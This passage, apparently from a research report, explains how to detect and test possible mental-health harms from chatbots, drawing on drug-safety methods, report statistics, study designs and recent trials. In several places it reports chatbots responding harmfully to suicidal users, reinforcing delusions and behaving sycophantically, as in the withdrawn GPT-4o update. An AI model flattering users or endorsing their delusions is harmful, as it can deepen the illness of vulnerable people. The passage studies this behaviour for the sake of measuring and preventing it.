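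In an example from Dai and colleagues, a group has 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, and no group sends more than b = 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. The group's risk must then be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If b could be as high as 2, the minimum would be 0.875, and the reports would not show that the group's risk is above average. An analyst can't determine b from the reports alone and has to estimate it from other evidence or assume it.

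Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the absolute rate of harm, but calculating it requires knowing how often harmed and unharmed people each report. In their example, a group has 1.5 times its expected share of reports, its unharmed members report at the population's average rate, and its harmed members report at twice that rate. At least half of the group must then have been harmed. For a rare harm such as psychosis, small errors in the assumed reporting rate of unharmed people would overwhelm the result, because nearly everyone is unharmed.

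#### The vaccine test

Dai and colleagues tested the method by replaying reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later studies had established that the risk was highest in young men. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, an American database. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. They estimated the size of each group from government figures, multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were that age by the share who were that sex.

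After each new report, the program checked whether any group had significantly more than twice its expected share. Checking so often would normally produce many false alarms, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for repeated checks and for testing 29 groups at once. They set the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%.

The researchers tried three versions of the test. All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed after 241 to 530 reports, in May, when American regulators had only just authorised vaccination for ages 12 to 15. The fastest version relies on an approximation that can fail with few reports, so the researchers required at least 25 before it could flag a group. When they raised the threshold from twice to three times the expected share, the tests still flagged the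 young men, after 70 to 111 reports.

This is an impressive result from few reports, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew the answer and searched only for myocarditis, which doctors had begun to suspect as a side effect in early 2021. Myocarditis also has a clearer definition than "AI psychosis", and governments recorded who had been vaccinated, whereas a chatbot register would have no equivalent record of who had used chatbots.

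### Is ChatGPT over-represented in the support-group reports?

ChatGPT appears in 126 of the Human Line Project's 185 reports, or 68%. Mengesha and colleagues use estimates that its share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60% during 2024 and 2025. Its over-representation, which is its share of reports divided by its share of traffic, is therefore between 68/75 = 0.91 and 68/60 = 1.13. Even if ChatGPT users sent no more reports per harm than other users, the minimum for their relative risk would be at most 1.13. If they sent up to 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, the minimum would be between 0.73 and 0.91, so the reports are not evidence that ChatGPT is riskier than average.

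With 185 reports, chance also makes ChatGPT's share uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 75%, nearly the same range as the traffic estimates. This interval does not account for biases, such as the survey form having a tick box for ChatGPT but not for Gemini or Claude.

The comparison also doesn't rule out a true relative risk above 1 for ChatGPT, because a minimum below 1 is only a lower bound. To rule this out, an analyst would need to know that ChatGPT users don't send unusually few reports per harm. Publicity suggests they send more than average, which would make ChatGPT's true relative risk lower than its over-representation. If they sent 1.2 times the average number of reports per harm (an invented figure), the relative risk would be between 0.76 and 0.94.

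The method is also poorly suited to a product that dominates the market. If ChatGPT had 75% of the traffic and every single report, it would be over-represented by a factor of only 1.33. With 60% of the traffic, the maximum would be 1.67. The threshold of 2 that Dai and colleagues used for vaccines could never flag it, however dangerous it was. A direct comparison with other chatbots avoids this limit. For each unit of traffic, ChatGPT had between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many reports as the other products combined. (This treats the 59 reports that don't mention ChatGPT as the others' total. Some of the 126 may name a second product.)

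Using user counts as the denominator changes the answer again. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* gives more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, more than 750 million active users for Gemini and between 18 and 30 million for Claude. ChatGPT would then have about 54% of the users of these three products, and its over-representation would be 1.26. That implies a slightly higher risk if b is 1.25, but not if b is 1.3. These counts are doubtful denominators because the companies may define an active user differently, many people use several products, and companion apps such as Character.AI are missing. Web traffic, in turn, leaves out use through phone apps and doesn't measure how long people talk.

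The most relevant denominator would be the hours users spent in personal or emotional conversation with each chatbot in mid-2025, when most of the illnesses with a known start date began. Only the chatbot companies could supply this figure.

### Comparing trends in harm and exposure

Reporting biases matter less if they stay the same from year to year, because they then cancel out of a trend. Mengesha and colleagues use this idea to compare the growth of a harm with the growth of exposure. They call a trend "escalating" if both exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is not, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but harm per unit is not falling, and "receding" if neither exposure nor harm per unit is getting worse. They leave the trend unclassified when the evidence is too weak to decide.

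They applied the method to the same conversations they had looked for in the incident databases. The exposure was every conversation in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm was those in which the chatbot responded harmfully. No public source counts either, so they built the estimates in steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly user numbers and filled in the missing months.
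2. They multiplied by 18%, the estimated share of users in the United States, and divided by ChatGPT's share of traffic to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, following OpenAI's estimate, and added up the conversations for each year.
4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they estimated from OpenAI's published tests. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

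| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with harmful responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harmful responses increased, but more slowly than the conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as mitigating. (They print the last calculation as 3/1.7, which is upside down, but their answer of 0.55 is about right.)

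To express their uncertainty, they ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a 59% weight to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". They chose the error factors by rough judgement. The simulation also varied harm and exposure independently, but they had calculated harm from exposure, so an error in the number of users would affect both.

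#### Where the falling rate comes from

The exposure estimate does not show whether users' mental health changed. OpenAI published its 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years, so the threefold rise reflects only the growth in users. If the share of users in distress had doubled during 2025, the estimate would not have shown it. OpenAI's figure also covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a narrower category than seeking support over suicidal thoughts.

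Dividing harm by exposure cancels out the 0.15% and leaves the average share of undesired responses, weighted by the number of conversations each month. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's scores for its own models. If Mengesha and colleagues had kept the share at 60% throughout, harm would have tripled along with exposure.

Those scores come from conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the error rates do not represent average use. The figure of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 may therefore be far too high. The trend could still be right if the hard conversations exaggerated the error rate equally for old and new models, but nobody has shown that they did.

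OpenAI's results also vary with the measure. Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that undesired responses on suicide and self-harm fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o for OpenAI found a reduction of only 52%. If the share had fallen by 52% in August 2025 and stayed there, the estimate for 2025 would be about 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and the trend would still count as mitigating.

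The estimates differ even more for psychosis and mania. On OpenAI's automated test, the share of responses that met its standards rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures in recent real conversations fell by 65% from the August version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the newer version than from GPT-4o. An analyst who extended the trend method to psychosis could get very different results depending on which figure they used.

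The AI research group Transluce provided an outside check in August 2026 by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, though they would still help with creative writing that might concern the user's own death. These results support the view that responses have improved at OpenAI and other companies. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so ordinary users may have received different replies.

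Transluce counts responses rather than injuries, as do Mengesha and colleagues. One user may ignore a harmful reply, while another may attempt suicide after a conversation in which every reply met OpenAI's standards. If the most vulnerable people have the longest conversations, or keep using older models, injuries could rise even as the average response improves. Injuries could also fall faster than the response scores if the worst replies, which may cause most of the injuries, disappeared first.

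## Confirming or dismissing a signal

After a signal appears, regulators look for evidence that doesn't depend on who chose to send a report. They may order a trial, pool the results of existing trials or compare patients using health records. European regulators confirmed the finasteride signal, but the signals for two other drugs with similar psychiatric reports had different outcomes.

### Varenicline and the EAGLES trial

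Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. Some patients reported suicidal behaviour, hostility and depression, and in 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the drug a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. Bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, received one too. The reports were hard to interpret because nicotine withdrawal can itself cause anxiety, depression and hostility.

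The FDA therefore required the manufacturers to run a trial, EAGLES. Between 2011 and 2015 it enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of whom had a stable psychiatric disorder. Researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. Participants also took dummy versions of the other treatments, so neither they nor the staff knew who was receiving which treatment.

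*Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's main outcome, which combined 16 kinds of symptom, including delusions, mania and suicidal behaviour. Trained interviewers asked every participant about them, and events counted whether or not anyone thought the drug had caused them. Most symptoms had to be at least moderate, but those typical of nicotine withdrawal counted only if severe. Combining symptoms made the outcome common enough to study. The planners expected it in 3.5% of people without a psychiatric disorder and 7% of those with one, and calculated that 2,000 people per treatment would be enough to detect a 75% increase.

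A safety announcement by the FDA (2016) gives these results:

| Participants with a significant psychiatric event | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric disorder | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

In December 2016, the FDA removed the boxed warnings about these effects but kept less prominent ones because it judged that some risk remained, especially for people with a history of mental illness. European regulators had already dropped their warning on varenicline (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*).

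The trial did not settle the question for smokers with psychiatric disorders. Beard and colleagues, some of whom worked or had worked for the manufacturers, calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a predicted increase in risk with how well they fit no increase. A value below 1/3 is reasonable evidence of no increase, and one above 3 of an increase. For varenicline, the Bayes factor was 0.07 among all participants but 0.52 among those with psychiatric disorders, which is inconclusive. In that group, the data ruled out only increases of about seven percentage points or more.

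The result also depended on which psychiatric events were counted. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, included events of any severity and concluded that bupropion increases them, even though over 95% of its data on these events came from EAGLES. Chatbot researchers will need to set a severity threshold before they see their results.

### GLP-1 drugs and suicidality

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide treat diabetes and obesity. KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a 2023 Reuters review that found 265 American reports since 2010 of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among people taking these or similar drugs. European and American regulators started investigating in July 2023.

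The European Medicines Agency's safety committee asked the manufacturers for more data and examined two studies of electronic health records. According to the agency's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024), the committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. It left the product information unchanged.

The American review took longer. Early results showed no association, but individual trials had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The FDA (2026) then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidality, depression or psychosis. It also used insurance claims to compare 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes treatment, and found no increase in intentional self-harm.

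In January 2026, the FDA asked the manufacturers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warnings about suicidality. The warnings dated from the drugs' approval and were based on experience with older weight-loss medicines, not on the reports that prompted the review.

The agreement between the two American studies is more convincing than either result alone because the studies had different weaknesses. Randomisation made the groups in the trials comparable, but suicidality was rare. The insurance study was much larger, but it covered only people with diabetes and would have missed suicidal thoughts that never led to self-harm.

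Reports can still produce an alarming ratio after such a review. Seijas-Amigo, Salgado-Barreira and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, found a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 18.1 for suicide among people taking the GLP-1 drug liraglutide for weight loss. That figure is based on 14 reports for liraglutide and only six for the four comparison drugs. The ROR for suicidal thoughts, which had many more reports, was 1.01.

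Chatbots have not been tested in 91 placebo-controlled trials, and insurance records don't show who uses them. Researchers would have to collect most of this evidence from scratch.

### Four ways to test chatbots

The main options differ in which biases they reduce:

| Design | What it reduces | What remains | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort with routine questions | Self-selected reports, selective questioning, faulty memory | Differences between heavy and light users, dropout | Repeated questions and health checks for everyone |
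| Each person's periods of heavy and light use | Stable differences between people, such as inherited risk | Sleep loss, drug use or early illness that coincides with heavy use | Dated records of use and a reliable onset date |
| Staggered releases of models or features | Users choosing their own exposure, publicity that reaches everyone | Other changes at the same time, use of other chatbots | The date each account received the change, plus health outcomes |
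| Usage logs linked to health records | Faulty memory, clinicians not asking about chatbots | People who refuse consent, untreated illness, differences between users | Consent, a way to match records, cooperation from companies and health services |

#### Cohorts

A cohort study recruits people before they fall ill, asks all of them about chatbot use and follows them over time. It can therefore show whether the chatbot use came before the illness, which a single survey can't. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 1.29 times as high among daily AI users as among other respondents. They note that depression could equally have led people to use AI more.

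Repeated surveys can help, but an illness may begin long before it is diagnosed. Researchers could exclude illnesses that began within, say, six months of the survey that measured chatbot use. They would also need to account for other differences between users. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) outlines a study of chatbot use and depression among 13- to 17-year-olds that would measure earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

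Dropout can make follow-up surveys unreliable for confirming or dismissing a signal. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. The study used a statistical correction that relies on assumptions about why people left. With this much dropout, a study of rare illness could reach the wrong conclusion if even a few of the 743 missing people had become psychotic. Health records would help because they can show what happened to people who stop answering surveys.

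#### Comparing each person with themselves

Instead of comparing users with non-users, researchers could study people who became ill and ask whether their illnesses began disproportionately often during heavy chatbot use. Suppose 200 people each have a first psychotic episode during a year in which they used a chatbot heavily for two months and lightly for ten. (All the figures are invented.) If 60 episodes began in the heavy months and 140 in the light ones, then

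Rate ratio = (60 / 2) / (140 / 10) = 30 / 14 ≈ 2.1

Inherited risk and childhood trauma can't explain this ratio, because each person has the same history in both periods. But reverse causation can, since people may use a chatbot more because they are already becoming ill. Suppose sleep trackers and messages to friends show that 30 of the 60 people were already ill when their heavy use began. Those onsets belong in the light months, and the ratio falls to (30 / 2) / (170 / 10), or about 0.9. The result depends heavily on accurate onset dates.

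Researchers must also decide how to treat the time after symptoms begin. Hospital staff may take a patient's phone away, so the illness itself can reduce chatbot use. One solution is to compare the weeks just before the first symptom only with earlier weeks.

#### Staggered releases

When a company gives a new feature to some users before others, the waiting group shows what would probably have happened without it. In an invented example, psychotic episodes rise from 20 to 32 per million users a month in the early group, and from 20 to 24 in the waiting group. The waiting group's rise of four may reflect publicity or better detection. The early group's additional rise of eight is the estimated effect of the feature. If the waiting group shows a similar jump when it gets the feature, the evidence is stronger.

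Comparing users who get a change early with those who get it later works best if the company chooses the early group at random. If paying customers or people in one country get it first, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the change. Successive changes must also be far enough apart for researchers to separate their effects, unlike ChatGPT's memory feature and the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which both arrived in April 2025.

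Companies already run randomised tests on users. *SAGE* (2026) describes tests of different instructions for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The system monitors safety during each test and automatically restores the earlier version if the chatbot handles crises less well. Measuring health outcomes in such tests would require following users outside the app, including those who stop using it.

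#### Linking logs to health records

Record linkage would combine exact dates and hours of chatbot use with diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions. Participants would give permission, and an independent body could match the records and remove names before researchers saw them.

Usage logs matter because they may not confirm what people report about their chatbot use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the trial ended, these participants said they used AI less than the control group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the change in use did not differ significantly between the groups. The participants may have misjudged their use, or the smaller sample may have hidden a real difference.

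Those 326 people were about three quarters of those who completed the follow-up. Consent might be much lower among people who are becoming paranoid, and linking their records could feed their suspicions. Researchers could ask for permission when people are well and let them withdraw it later.

### Why an ordinary trial can't measure psychosis

In a trial, researchers could randomly assign people to keep using chatbots or to stop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

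n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the risk among people who stop and p₂ the risk among those who continue. The table uses the background rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year for those who stop. The effects are invented.

| Effect of continued chatbot use | New cases per 100,000 a year (stop, continue) | Participants needed for a one-year trial |
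|---|---|---|
| Doubles the risk | 26.6, 53.2 | 177,000 |
| Raises it by half | 26.6, 39.9 | 590,000 |
| Raises it by a tenth | 26.6, 29.3 | 12.4 million |
| Adds one case per 100,000 | 26.6, 27.6 | 85 million |

These totals assume that nobody drops out or breaks the rules. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 19% of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey had used an AI assistant when they were supposed to abstain. Keeping 88,000 people away from chatbots for a year would be much harder.

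Existing trials are far too small to confirm or dismiss a signal of a rare harm such as psychosis. The largest one discussed here, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. At the background rate, we would expect one new case of psychotic disorder in about 24 trials of that size and length.

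#### Studying people at higher risk

Researchers could instead recruit people with early symptoms. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a clinical model in which 11% of people with moderate early symptoms go on to develop psychosis. A trial would need about 390 people per group if stopping chatbot use halved that risk, and about 14,700 per group if it lowered the risk from 11% to 10%.

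It would be unethical to give people at high risk a chatbot that researchers suspect of worsening delusions. Researchers could instead ask some existing users to stop using it, or give them a version that challenges unlikely beliefs, while everyone continued to receive ordinary care. The result might not apply to people without early symptoms.

#### Milder outcomes

A trial can be small if it measures a more common outcome or a continuous one, such as a score on a symptom scale. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in that score, a trial needs about 390 people per group, even in the general population.

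According to Mehta and colleagues, many people hold some delusion-like belief, but clinical delusions involve more preoccupation, firmer conviction and greater distress. A trial could use such a scale to measure all three each week, and could also track hours of sleep and symptoms of mania. Researchers could also ask about delusion-like experiences, as Buck and Maheux did in their survey.

A change in a milder outcome would not prove that chatbots cause psychosis. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some versions of the chatbot made users more attached to it without measurably affecting their mental health. A cohort study would need to show that people whose conviction or sleep worsened during chatbot use later became ill more often. Even then, a chatbot might affect scores on the scale and the illness differently.

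### What controlled experiments on people have found

Only a few experiments have randomly varied people's chatbot use or the chatbot's behaviour for several weeks. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that an earlier trial of different chatbot modes had no group that stopped using chatbots. Without such a group, a trial can show which design is better but not whether using any chatbot does harm.

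#### Stopping AI use for two weeks

In a mid-2026 study, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI addresses and checked participants' accounts for ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), which also reported more contact with other people. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

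The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to help them. In the two-week group, 86% answered the final survey, compared with only 74% of the control group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing answers. The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not vary with the time they spent on it each day. This is some evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, although participants estimated their own daily use.

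#### Changing how the chatbot behaves

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. The chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people.

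On a measure relevant to grandiosity, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than users of the neutral one did. But the system kept no memory between conversations, and three weeks of scheduled chats are very different from the sleepless nights described in published cases.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and belief that AI is actually conscious by 5 points. That belief was the most common theme in the support-group reports, but such a small change in questionnaire answers does not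 amount to a delusion.

The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made no difference either. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (a difference of 0.06). Comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political discussions helped slightly and the emotional ones had no effect, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or many.

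A smaller trial also found little average effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

#### Why an average can hide a rare harm

These trials are good evidence that a few weeks of moderate use do not greatly change the average person's mood, but they provide very little evidence about rare harm. Suppose a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations, a severe deterioration, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would move by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for even the trial by Kirk and colleagues to detect.

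### What tests of model responses add

Researchers can also test chatbots directly. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for replies to the psychotic statements as for replies to the neutral ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto.

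Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested longer conversations. They generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of addiction, psychosis, suicide and other harms, and ran each scenario with four models. Another model classified 37% of the replies it rated as making harm more likely. But the researchers had written the simulated users to deteriorate in stages, so the users' decline was built into the simulation. They also gave the rating model each reply without the earlier conversation.

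Such results can go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 run through the developer interface in August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as protective ones, and in October the reverse. Reports of test results should therefore give the test date as well as the model name.

Researchers have also studied how agreeable replies could change beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly. Even this user could become confident in a false belief when the chatbot favoured evidence for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot with its default settings made them more confident but brought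 them no closer to the rule.

Together, these studies make a mechanism for harm plausible. Chatbots can produce replies that support delusions, and agreeable replies can make people surer of a mistake. None shows that a healthy person became psychotic or that a patient got worse. Someone who is already ill may become surer of a delusion whatever the chatbot writes.

The tests would be more useful combined with health data. If one chatbot version performs much worse than the next, researchers could predict that illness will fall as users switch. If illness then fell only among those who switched, that would link the test results to illness, which more simulated conversations could not do.

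### Acting before there is proof

Seven years passed between the boxed warning on varenicline and its removal. A company may replace a chatbot model several times in that time, so waiting for a comparable trial could mean never acting on the version that caused concern.

A simple rule is to act when

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the harm is real, B is the harm a measure would prevent if so, and C is the measure's cost, including lost benefits. Suppose a measure would prevent 4,500 psychotic episodes a year if chatbots cause them, and would do as much harm in other ways as 300 episodes. It is worthwhile if p is above 300/4,500, or about 7%. If its cost were equivalent to 3,000 episodes, p would have to exceed 67%. (All these figures are invented, and people will disagree about how to compare psychosis with lost emotional support.)

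Varenicline shows how large the lost benefits can be. In the trial, 18% of smokers with psychiatric disorders who took varenicline abstained from week 9 to week 24, compared with 8% of those on placebo. If a warning led 1,000 such smokers to take nothing instead of varenicline, about 100 fewer would abstain for that period. The trial's rates also suggest that at most about 27 fewer would have a significant psychiatric event. Most of these events were not serious, and the true difference may be smaller or zero.

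Chatbots can also benefit users. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a well-being app called Flourish reported more positive emotions and a stronger sense of belonging than a control group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. These were specialised products, so a general-purpose chatbot might not help as much. Still, a ban on all emotional conversation would probably take something useful from many people.

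Severe harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, especially if the measure is easy to reverse should the signal prove false. For example, clinicians can ask about chatbot use, and companies can discourage all-night sessions or stop a chatbot from endorsing claims of special powers. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update without waiting for proof of illness. Permanently removing a widely used service would need much stronger evidence.

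Even a reversible change can hurt some users. When the trial by Kirk and colleagues ended, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. A company that suddenly makes a companion cold could distress people who depend on it, so it should check on those users first and introduce the change gradually.

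#### Who has the data and the power to act

AI companies can act fastest because they control the models. Outside researchers need diagnoses from health services and usage data from the companies, which have a stake in the results.

The FDA dealt with a similar conflict of interest by requiring a trial and making the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion pay for it. Chatbot companies' reporting duties would not produce such a trial, but public authorities can apply pressure in other ways. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that in December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Au Yeung and colleagues write that public discussion has already led companies to introduce safeguards and fund research.

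A voluntary agreement could follow the EAGLES model. Companies would pay for the study and randomise the release of a feature. Before the release, independent clinicians would choose the outcomes and the threshold for stopping. A separate group would analyse the linked health data and have the right to publish the results. A company would still need to be able to withdraw its feature at once, even if this ended the study early.
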